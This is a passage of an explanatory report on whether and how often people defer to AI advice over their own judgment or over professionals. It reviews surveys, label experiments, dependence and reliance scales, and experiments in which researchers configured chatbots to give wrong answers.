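In August 2026, several news outlets reported that AI had caused an "expertise recession", a phrase from another Use.AI survey, of 15,428 adults. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reports that 64% were more confident about challenging what professionals told them. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession" as people increasingly question professional advice* adds that 53% used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agreed, and that 46% said credentials carried less weight than they once did. Younger adults were more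 likely to say that AI had made it easier for them to question a professional's advice: 70% of 18- to 34-year-olds said so, but only 49% of people aged 45 or older.

None of these answers shows that anyone sided with an AI over a professional. A patient who checks her doctor's explanation with a chatbot may find that the two agree. If they don't, she may question the doctor further and still follow the doctor's advice. Use.AI defines the "recession" as a decline in automatic deference to professionals, which could mean people defer less to everyone, including AI. No questionnaire or sampling method for the survey has turned up, so it's unclear whom the 15,428 respondents represent.

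Surveys with better methods show no collapse in trust in doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in April 2025 that 90% of US adults had confidence in their primary care provider as a source of trustworthy health information. In August 2026, 87% of 1,904 adults were confident in their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider, according to Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026). Confidence in the three main federal health agencies had dropped to around 60%, but that decline may be unrelated to chatbots. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) dates it to 2025, after the change of administration and the appointment of a new health secretary.

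Many Americans trust both AI and their doctor. In Annenberg's 2025 survey, 63% considered AI-generated summaries in search results at least somewhat reliable on health, but only 36% were comfortable with AI in clinical decisions (Medical Economics, *Most Americans trust AI-generated health information, study says*).

Use.AI once asked people to compare AI's influence with that of the people around them. In Cooperative Agency's *Adults are increasingly outsourcing major life decisions to AI*, 29% of respondents said they had used AI to assess job offers or possible career changes. Of those, 47% said its evaluation influenced their decision more than advice from friends, family or colleagues. That implies about 14% of all respondents gave AI more weight than people they knew when making a career decision.

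Even this doesn't show that AI and the friends disagreed. A woman whose sister and chatbot both advise her to take a job may say the chatbot influenced her more because it went through the contract clause by clause. She might also say this if her sister had offered no opinion. To count how often people side with AI, a pollster would have to ask about the last time an AI and a particular person gave them conflicting advice, and whose advice they followed. No survey found so far includes these questions.

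There is some evidence that users notice when an AI's advice conflicts with what they know. In the West Health survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These users had at least judged the advice for themselves, though the survey doesn't show whether they followed it.

### When only the label changes

Unlike a survey, an experiment can separate a preference for AI from a preference for advice that is quicker, cheaper or better. The experimenters give everyone the same advice, but tell some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. Any difference in how often the two groups follow the advice is then due to the label.

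Two older lines of research seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

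Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates, then gave them advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. They reported in 2019 that participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and named this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

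The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg and colleagues didn't show participants any record of failure. Logg's results also suggest that people more readily rank an algorithm above another person than above themselves. A study of whether AI can replace a stranger's estimate may therefore overstate how easily it replaces the user's own.

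Later work tried to find out who shows which tendency. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only urban adults.

Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of their tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation in most rounds, and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing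 and training or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected the results. These results suggest that a single figure for a country would average people who are averse to AI with people who are prone to automation bias.

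In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the share of rounds in which people in each group changed their answer after seeing a recommendation.

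| Adviser described as | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing and training | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Labelling the adviser as AI or human made almost no difference. The young public changed their answers one percentage point more often for an AI than for a human, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If the human analyst's rate is the baseline, more than nine-tenths of their switching after AI advice would have happened with a human adviser too. Differences between the conditions were statistically significant in the much larger full nine-country sample. The cadets responded to a more useful cue, switching nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing, whether it was human or AI.

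The switching rates in the table are less certain than the comparisons between them. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates of 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, about double those in the table.

Kahn and colleagues also measured how often participants followed wrong AI advice, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer. They report that the public did so in 9.0% of all easier rounds with AI advice and the cadets in 3.9%, but these totals include rounds in which the advice was right. A separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice better measures how often a bad recommendation changed someone's mind. It estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

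The paper's other main finding is that both groups rejected correct AI advice (in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets) far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but the total number of rounds gives reason to doubt that. AI advice appeared in about four rounds out of nine, so 702 people playing five easier rounds would see it about 1,560 times, and the paper counts 1,592 rounds. That total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

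Among the young public, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while the cadets disagreed by a margin of 6.9 points. Yet both groups responded almost the same way to the AI label as to the human analyst label. So believing that AI is generally more accurate than people is weak evidence that someone will rank a particular AI's advice above a particular person's.

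Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' caution, but the comparison can't confirm this. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public group. They also took part three years after the public survey, which was done in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Participants had only one adviser at a time, so the experiment can show whether people follow an AI more readily than they follow a human, but not which they choose when the two disagree.

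### Advice without a label

Hiding the source instead tests whether people prefer what an AI writes. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the highest-rated reply, another highly rated reply, and one new reply each from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice then rated the four replies without being told who wrote them.

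The raters ranked both models above the best human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They preferred the AI replies even though they found them easier to recognise as AI. GPT-4o beat the more advanced GPT-5 on most measures.

Part of AI's advantage seems to come from the writing. In a second study with new comparisons, Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the human replies, and these revised replies ranked first for overall effectiveness. The human replies also came only from strangers on a forum who knew just what the post contained, whereas an old friend would know, for example, whether the person asking had tried the same plan before.

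If a man follows a chatbot's plan because he finds it clearer and more practical than the replies on Reddit, he has judged the advice on its merits, so this would not count as authority displacement.

### A preference that depends on the subject

In the Oxford survey, Enock and Margetts also asked people how much they trusted chatbots and other sources to be accurate on each of the six topics. They defined an expert separately for each topic. The middle columns show the share who trusted each source at least somewhat.

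| Topic | Experts | Online search | Friends and family | Chatbots | Newspapers and TV | Social media | Could have rated chatbots above experts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 97% | 82% | 80% | 67% | 42% | 19% | 21% |
| Legal matters | 97% | 85% | 76% | 69% | 42% | 18% | 22% |
| Elections | 87% | 79% | 80% | 63% | 56% | 27% | 29% |
| Personal relationships | 78% | 48% | 90% | 38% | 30% | 18% | 32% |
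| Climate change | 91% | 81% | 66% | 70% | 60% | 28% | 33% |
| Public services | 88% | 90% | 87% | 71% | 57% | 32% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. To rate a chatbot above an expert on the survey's four-point scale, a respondent had to trust the chatbot "very much" or trust the expert less than "somewhat". On health, 18% trusted chatbots very much and 3% trusted experts less than somewhat, so at most 21% could have rated the chatbot higher. The true share is probably far smaller, since many of the 18% will also have trusted experts very much.

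These figures, like the label experiments, suggest that people do not generally prefer AI to other people. Chatbots ranked below experts and above newspapers, television and social media on every topic. They ranked above friends and family only on climate change, where a friend is unlikely to know much, and trailed them by 52 points on relationships, where a friend may know both people involved. Respondents seem to have cared more about who was likely to know the answer than about whether the source was human.

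The pattern could change as more people use chatbots. In the Oxford survey, weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times higher than everyone else's, depending on the topic. KFF found a similar gap in the United States, where 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it on health at least a fair amount, compared with 18% of those who had not. Surveys taken at a single moment can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

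Enock and Margetts have published their anonymised data, so anyone could replace the ceilings in the table with a count of the people who rated a chatbot above an expert, or above their own friends and family, on each topic.

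## Can people report their own deference?

Nearly all the survey figures so far come from people describing their own behaviour. That works reasonably well for simple facts, such as whether someone has ever opened a chatbot. But to report deference accurately, a person has to notice it, remember it, be willing to admit it and understand the question as the pollster meant it.

### Why answers come out too low or too high

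People don't always notice when they defer to AI, which pushes survey estimates down. Suppose a man thinks his landlord is allowed to keep his deposit, until a chatbot tells him otherwise. A week later, he believes the landlord has to pay it back. If a pollster asks whether he has ever let an AI override his judgment, he will probably say no, because the belief now feels like his own. Experiments have even found people growing more confident after adopting a wrong AI answer.

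Questions about AI's mistakes have the same problem, because people can only report the errors they noticed. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to help chatbot users judge whether answers are accurate, 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from chatbots in the past 30 days. The other 19% may have received better answers, or they may have believed the wrong ones, so the people who defer most could report the fewest errors.

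Embarrassment probably lowers estimates too. A lawyer may not want to admit that she dropped her own reading of a contract because a chatbot disagreed with it. Employees at a company that rewards AI use could instead exaggerate how much they defer to it.

Vague wording mostly pushes estimates up, because "rely on" covers everything from checking a spelling to choosing a treatment, and "dependence" is no clearer. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), researchers asked young adults to define AI dependence and then say whether they identified with the definition. This is a good way to learn what people mean by the word, but a count of those who said yes could combine people who use a chatbot every day with people who can't choose a meal without one. The researchers also asked whether participants knew someone who was dependent, which may get around embarrassment, but several participants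 could be thinking of the same person.

People also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Researchers can counter this by wording some statements in the opposite direction, but many don't. All 11 items in one widely used AI dependence scale are worded in the same direction, so a respondent who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score for dependence.

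Nobody has measured how large these errors are for deference to AI, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

### Rating yourself as a source

In the 1980s, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski developed a theory that suggests a better question than "do you trust AI?". He used "epistemic authority" for the extent to which someone is inclined to treat a source as valid and unquestioned (Bar-Tal, Stasiuk and Maksymiuk, *What Makes You Think That You Are a Health Expert?*, 2018). For the philosophers discussed earlier, an authority has to be in a better position to know, but in Kruglanski's sense a source has authority if a person treats it that way, even if it's usually wrong.

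In this theory, people give each source, including themselves, more or less authority depending on the subject. A researcher could therefore ask people to rate their own knowledge of health, their doctor's and a chatbot's on the same scale, then do the same for law or money. The theory predicts that people who consider themselves experts on a subject will tend to keep their own view when another source contradicts it. If so, the gap between a person's ratings of themselves and the chatbot should give some indication of which view they would keep if the two disagreed. The Oxford survey by Enock and Margetts came close to this design by asking about trust in six sources on six topics, but it didn't include respondents themselves among the sources.

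Bar-Tal and colleagues asked 343 Polish adults who didn't work in health care to rate their own health knowledge. The participants responded to nine statements, such as "I have much knowledge on health issues", on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). They also took a 30-question test of medical knowledge. The correlation between the two scores was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so tested knowledge accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how people rated themselves.

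The scale is still useful, since it is meant to record what people think of their own knowledge. But a person who ranks a chatbot above herself may know more than she thinks, so the ranking can't show whether she would be right to defer. The ranking is also a general opinion rather than a record of what she did, and Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment suggests that such opinions predict behaviour poorly.

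### Scales for dependence, reliance and trust

Since 2025, psychologists have published many questionnaires about generative AI. Respondents usually rate their agreement with a list of statements, and the researchers average or add up the ratings.

Most of the dependence scales borrow from earlier work on addiction to the internet, smartphones or social media. The Generative AI Dependency Scale has 11 items in three groups: preoccupation with AI, negative consequences of using it, and "withdrawal", meaning discomfort when it isn't available. Its developers tested it on 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore, and Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter later tested a Turkish version on 640 people (*Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, 2026). *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI* quotes one item, "I get frustrated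 or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI", from a survey of 1,869 Chinese students.

A programmer could agree strongly with that item after an outage and still check every line the AI writes. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month and believes whatever it says would score low. The item "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI", quoted in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, comes closer to measuring deference. But someone whom the AI persuaded with good reasons should agree with this item too.

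The LLM-D12, a 12-item scale, separates "instrumental" dependency, which covers tasks and decisions, from "relationship" dependency, which covers companionship. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested it on 386 people in Spain in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*. One item on the scale is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". This item is about feeling less confident without AI, whereas authority displacement is about what people do when AI disagrees with them. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) says that the scale isn't meant to diagnose a clinical addiction.

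Scales with nearly the same name can cover quite different things. The 12-item dependency scale in *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students’ Academic Achievement* includes students' trust in AI and the sense of security they get from it. The 15-item scale in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* has a set of items on loss of autonomy, including "People around me have commented that I can’t work/think without AI". That item concerns other people's opinions of the user, not a question on which they and the AI disagree.

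Reliance scales include more questions about how people work with AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews one by Hou and colleagues that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. People fill it in straight after solving a problem with AI, so they have less to remember. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a 20-item scale to distinguish students by how much control they keep over their ideas and how critically they evaluate the AI's text. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) presents another 20-item scale and compares it with interviews with 14 participants. The interviews helped check whether students understood the items, but they are also self-reports.

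Trust scales measure behaviour less directly. Verí reports that McGrath and colleagues tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on current AI and developed a three-item version. Scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on a system, which may differ from whether they did.

| Scale | Items | Tested on | Sample item or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-epistemic authority in health | 9 | 343 Polish adults | "I have much knowledge on health issues" |
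| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | 1,333 people in the US and Singapore | "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI" |
| LLM-D12, Spanish version | 12 | 386 people in Spain | "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" |
| Students' GenAI dependency scale | 12 | 150 students, in a pilot | Anxiety when unable to use AI |
| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | 13 | 1,341 people | Checking AI's output |
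| LLM Reliance Scale | 20 | 143 people, in a pilot | Keeping control of one's ideas |

None of the items quoted here describes a conflict between the AI's view and anyone else's, and none of the scales has a group of items about such conflicts. A respondent could get the highest score on any of the dependence scales even if an AI had never contradicted her.

### Why a score isn't a prevalence figure

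Suppose scores on a five-point dependence scale follow a bell curve with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 (invented numbers). If "dependent" means a score of 3 or more, 27% of people are dependent. With a cut-off of 3.5 the figure is 11%, and with 4 it's 3%. The scale itself provides no basis for choosing one cut-off over another.

Some test developers set cut-offs by rank. Verí describes a 12-question test of AI knowledge with a high cut-off at about the 85th percentile. This is fine for comparing one person with the rest. But if researchers set the cut-off for a dependence scale this way, about 15% of the original sample would count as dependent however they behaved. To set a meaningful cut-off, researchers would have to compare scores with an independent judgment of who is dependent, as they do when they check depression questionnaires against clinical interviews. For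 authority displacement, that would mean observing what people do when an AI contradicts them.

An average score can also mislead because of who filled in the scale. Tran and colleagues kept only people who used their main chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on it, which excluded about 15% of the original respondents. This makes sense for testing a dependence scale, but the group's average would overstate dependence in the general public.

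*Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* describes its dependency scores as self-reported tendencies that don't by themselves establish excessive reliance.

### What people say and what they do

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of stated and observed behaviour, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a 30-minute data-science task with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work on its own. Beforehand, participants rated how involved they usually were when working with AI, from 1 (the AI works autonomously) to 5 (full human involvement). Two researchers then used the same scale to rate how involved each person had been.

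Of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, seven claimed to be more involved than they were and none claimed to be less. On average, they overstated their involvement by about one point. Of the eight experts, three overstated their involvement and five understated it. One designer described his work with AI as human-led, but he pasted the entire brief into the agent, sent one more prompt and finished with a complete notebook. Afterwards, he couldn't explain how the model in it worked.

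If novices generally describe themselves as more involved than they are, surveys will underestimate how much they hand over to AI. But the participants had rated their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar to many of them. A designer who normally directs the AI closely may have answered honestly and then behaved differently because he knew little about data science. Participants with no view about how to build the model also weren't setting aside their own judgment when they followed the AI. The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so it can't show how large the gap between self-reports and behavior is elsewhere.

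Self-reports can also exaggerate AI's influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but that neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when their choices had real incentives. A survey of those participants' preferences would have made AI look more influential than it was.

People may also be poor judges of their own skill with AI. Verí combined three studies, with 2,765 participants in total, in which people rated their knowledge of AI and took a test of it. The correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so there may be no relationship. All three studies came from one research programme. People can misjudge even work they have just finished. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when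 it had slowed them down by about the same amount.

Self-reports are more informative when they concern particular habits. Verí notes that people who scored higher on the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which includes items about checking AI's output, judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered chatbot. Asking people what they do with AI's answers may therefore be more useful than asking how well they understand AI.

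In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues combined 106 results comparing people's reported use of technology, mostly phones and the internet, with logs from their devices. They found a correlation of about 0.38. Scores on scales of "problematic" use, which resemble the AI dependence scales, had a correlation of only about 0.25 with logged use. There appears to be no similar comparison for AI chatbots. A log of how often someone used a chatbot wouldn't show whether they deferred to it. But if people can't accurately report how long they spend on their phones, they are unlikely to do better with something as hard to notice as deference.

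### Asking about one event

Take the statement "I trust AI more than myself". One person may agree because she is thinking of long division, and another because he asks a chatbot what to say to his wife. Neither has reported doing anything. A pollster could replace it with this:

*In the past 30 days, has an AI chatbot contradicted what you already thought about your health, money, work or relationships? If so, think of the most recent time. What did you do?*

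- *I kept my original view.*
- *I went with the AI's answer because its reasons convinced me or I checked it elsewhere.*
- *I went with the AI's answer and didn't have a chance to look into it.*
- *I did something else, or haven't decided.*

Only the third answer would count as authority displacement. It includes an excuse, "didn't have a chance", because few people will choose an answer that makes them sound careless. To count cases where AI replaces another person's judgment, the pollster would change "what you already thought" to "what someone you asked had told you".

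The question covers only the latest disagreement, so it would miss someone who deferred to a chatbot on the 3rd of the month but kept their own view on the 20th. If people answered accurately, the result would be a minimum for the share who deferred at least once that month. People must also remember what they thought before they consulted the AI. The man with the deposit may now believe he was always sure of getting it back.

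### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the pollster knowing which of them did it. Suppose a pollster randomly splits 2,000 people into two equal groups. The control group sees four statements, such as "I cooked dinner at home last night" and "I have been abroad this year". The treatment group sees the same four plus a fifth: "In the past month, I gave up my own view on something important just because a chatbot disagreed." People in both groups report only how many of their statements are true.

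If the control group averages 2.10 true statements and the treatment group 2.22, the difference is 0.12. The ordinary statements should add about the same to both averages, so the fifth statement is true of an estimated 12% of people. The pollster can't tell which people these are unless someone reports that all five statements are true. The pollster should therefore choose ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

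The estimate is very imprecise, because the answers to the four ordinary statements vary so much from person to person. If the standard deviation in each group is 1, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 0.088, or about 9 percentage points.

The true figure could therefore be from about 3% to 21%. If the pollster had asked all 2,000 people directly and 12% had said yes, the margin would have been about 1.4 points. To get a list experiment's margin down to 3 points, the pollster would need about 8,500 people in each group.

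A list experiment is worthwhile only if embarrassment distorts direct answers a great deal. In 2020, Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor compared list experiments with direct questions on many sensitive topics and found that the distortion was typically under 10 percentage points. If 8% of people admitted to deferring when asked directly and a list experiment of this size gave 12%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

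A list experiment misses people who don't know they deferred, because they leave the fifth statement out of their count, just as they would answer no to a direct question. To find them, a researcher has to know what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

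## How much do people defer to AI in experiments?

Experimenters can record what people think before they see an AI's answer and decide when that answer will be wrong. Most experiments on deference use one of two designs. In one, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. In the other, participants can choose whether to consult an AI, without knowing that it will sometimes mislead them.

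### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number and people give a first estimate, researchers can measure how far the advice moves them. They call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman thinks a drive will take 40 minutes, a chatbot estimates 60, and she settles on 55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way to the chatbot's estimate. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

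People usually give other people's advice much less weight than that. A review cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when averaging the two would be more accurate.

A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If the errors of the person and the adviser are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate weight for the advice is:

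person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the typical error (standard deviation) is 20 minutes for the woman's estimates and 10 minutes for the chatbot's, the best weight to give the chatbot's estimate is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8, so her weight of 0.75 is slightly too low.

An average weight also doesn't show how many people gave up their own estimate. A group averages 0.75 if everyone moves three-quarters of the way to the advice, but also if three-quarters of them adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. Only complete adoption could be authority displacement, because someone who moves only partway still gives her own estimate some weight. Counting cases therefore requires each person's score, and even those scores become unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the woman had first guessed 58 minutes and finished on 57, her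 score would be −0.5, although she had moved by only one minute.

### Why the advice has to be wrong

For questions with a single right answer, researchers count occasions instead. The switch rate is the share of occasions when people change their first answer after seeing advice. It is most informative when limited to occasions when the advice differed from the first answer. The follow rate is the share of occasions when people adopt the AI's answer, usually counting only those when they consulted it. It doesn't require a first answer, so it can include people who would have given the same answer anyway.

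Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra, and 90 write down Canberra. The follow rate is 90%, but perhaps 60 of them already knew the answer. If the chatbot answers Sydney and 70 people write down Sydney, prior knowledge of the capital can't explain their answer. But some might have written Sydney without the chatbot, because it is a common mistake. To find out how many people the chatbot misled, experimenters need either a comparison group that answers without it or a record of what each person thought beforehand.

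People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may defer to it less, since they may want to defend their first answer. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, where everyone answered first, wrong AI advice led young members of the public to change their answers in an estimated 18% of the easier rounds. People have followed wrong answers far more often in experiments that let them consult the AI without answering first, though the tasks also differed.

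### Puzzles with a misleading chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants answered seven such questions. Those with access to AI had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question and could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants then typed their own answer. In total, 1,372 people took part, including a small online group that repeated the first experiment, and the combined analysis covers 9,593 answers.

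In Study 1, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory, 238 with access to the chatbot and 121 alone. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, and people with a faulty chatbot answered 31.5% correctly. The net loss of 14.3 percentage points, which Shaw and Nave round to 15 in their summary, is about 31% of the answers that would have been right. This suggests that wrong AI answers override people's judgment much less often than four times out of five.

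The table shows how the two results fit together, for every 100 questions on which the chatbot was set to be wrong.

| What happened | Out of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| People consulted the chatbot | 53 |
| They consulted it and adopted its wrong answer | 42 |
| They answered correctly | 31 or 32 |
| People without a chatbot answered correctly | 46 |
| Right answers lost overall | 14 |

People adopted 42 wrong answers but lost only 14 right ones, because many people would have answered wrong anyway. Without AI, people got 54 out of 100 wrong, and they probably often gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. In those cases, the chatbot agreed with the person's own judgment rather than replacing it.

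The loss was larger on the questions where people used the chatbot. When it was faulty, they adopted its wrong answer on 80% of those questions, so they were right on at most 20%. If they would otherwise have done about as well as people working alone, their accuracy fell from about 46% to 20% or less.

Even the 14 lost answers aren't a count of people who replaced their own judgment with the chatbot's. They leave out anyone who switched from a different wrong answer to the chatbot's, and they include people who asked the chatbot before forming a view but would have solved the puzzle if they had tried. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for a first answer, so their data don't distinguish these cases.

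Access to the chatbot also helped people when it was right, raising accuracy to 71.0%. With the chatbot right about half the time, participants averaged around 51%, which is slightly better than the 46% they would have managed alone. If people had consulted and followed it just as often whatever its quality, access would have improved their results as long as it was right more than 36% of the time:

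0.710p + 0.315(1 − p) = 0.458, so p = 0.36

Participants' confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to receive more faulty answers.

### Time pressure, money and trust

In Study 2, everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which measured how well they did alone. Some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. Study 3 used the same arrangement with 450 participants, but about half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every question whether they had been right. These changes were meant to make people more careful.

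| Condition | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Correct without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but didn't make them follow wrong answers more often. The pressure mainly affected those who rejected the chatbot's answer. Across all experiments, people under time pressure who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time.

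Rewards and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Feedback alone may have been enough, because people who immediately learn that the chatbot misled them have a good reason to check its next answer.

People given rewards and feedback followed fewer of the faulty chatbot's wrong answers, but they didn't lose fewer right answers. Their accuracy dropped from 64.2% alone to 45.5% with the chatbot, a loss of about 19 points. Without rewards or feedback, accuracy dropped from 42.4% to 30.7%, or about 12 points. People with rewards and feedback could solve more of the puzzles themselves, so each wrong answer they followed was more likely to replace a right one. As a share of the answers people would have got right alone, the loss was 29% with rewards and feedback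 and 28% without. The figures for working alone rest on one question per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 points could be due to chance.

Shaw and Nave also report that, across all experiments and conditions, people followed the AI's wrong answers 73.2% of the time. This is lower than the 80% in Study 1 because it includes groups such as the one with rewards and feedback, where the rate was about 58%. In the other cases, people rejected the AI's answer and either got the question right (19.7% of the total) or gave another wrong answer (7.1%).

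They classify every case of following a wrong answer as cognitive surrender, and every case of successfully rejecting one as cognitive offloading. But the chatbot gave reasons for its answers, so someone who thought about a plausible explanation and was persuaded by it would count as having surrendered. The labels are based on the outcome, and the experiments didn't observe the mental process that the labels imply.

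The follow rate is also a share of occasions, not of people. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants (35%) used the chatbot once or never, so they had almost no opportunity to follow it.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. They were about a quarter as high for each standard deviation of extra fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The link with trust appeared in the other experiments too. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have rated it low because they had caught the chatbot making mistakes.

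### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments counted right and wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues instead tested whether AI changes people's decisions about whether they know enough to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

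The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the conditions with rewards, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no rewards | 812 in both conditions | 17% | 1% |
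| 2, rewards | | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no rewards | 843 in both conditions | 32% | 2% |
| 3, rewards and a reminder before each question | | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically, no rewards | 853 in both conditions | 35% | 1% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically, rewards | | 39% | 7% |

Like the man buying a fuse, someone who has no idea what colour the uniform was has no answer of her own for the AI's to replace. But by accepting the AI's answer, she arguably gives up her judgment that she doesn't know.

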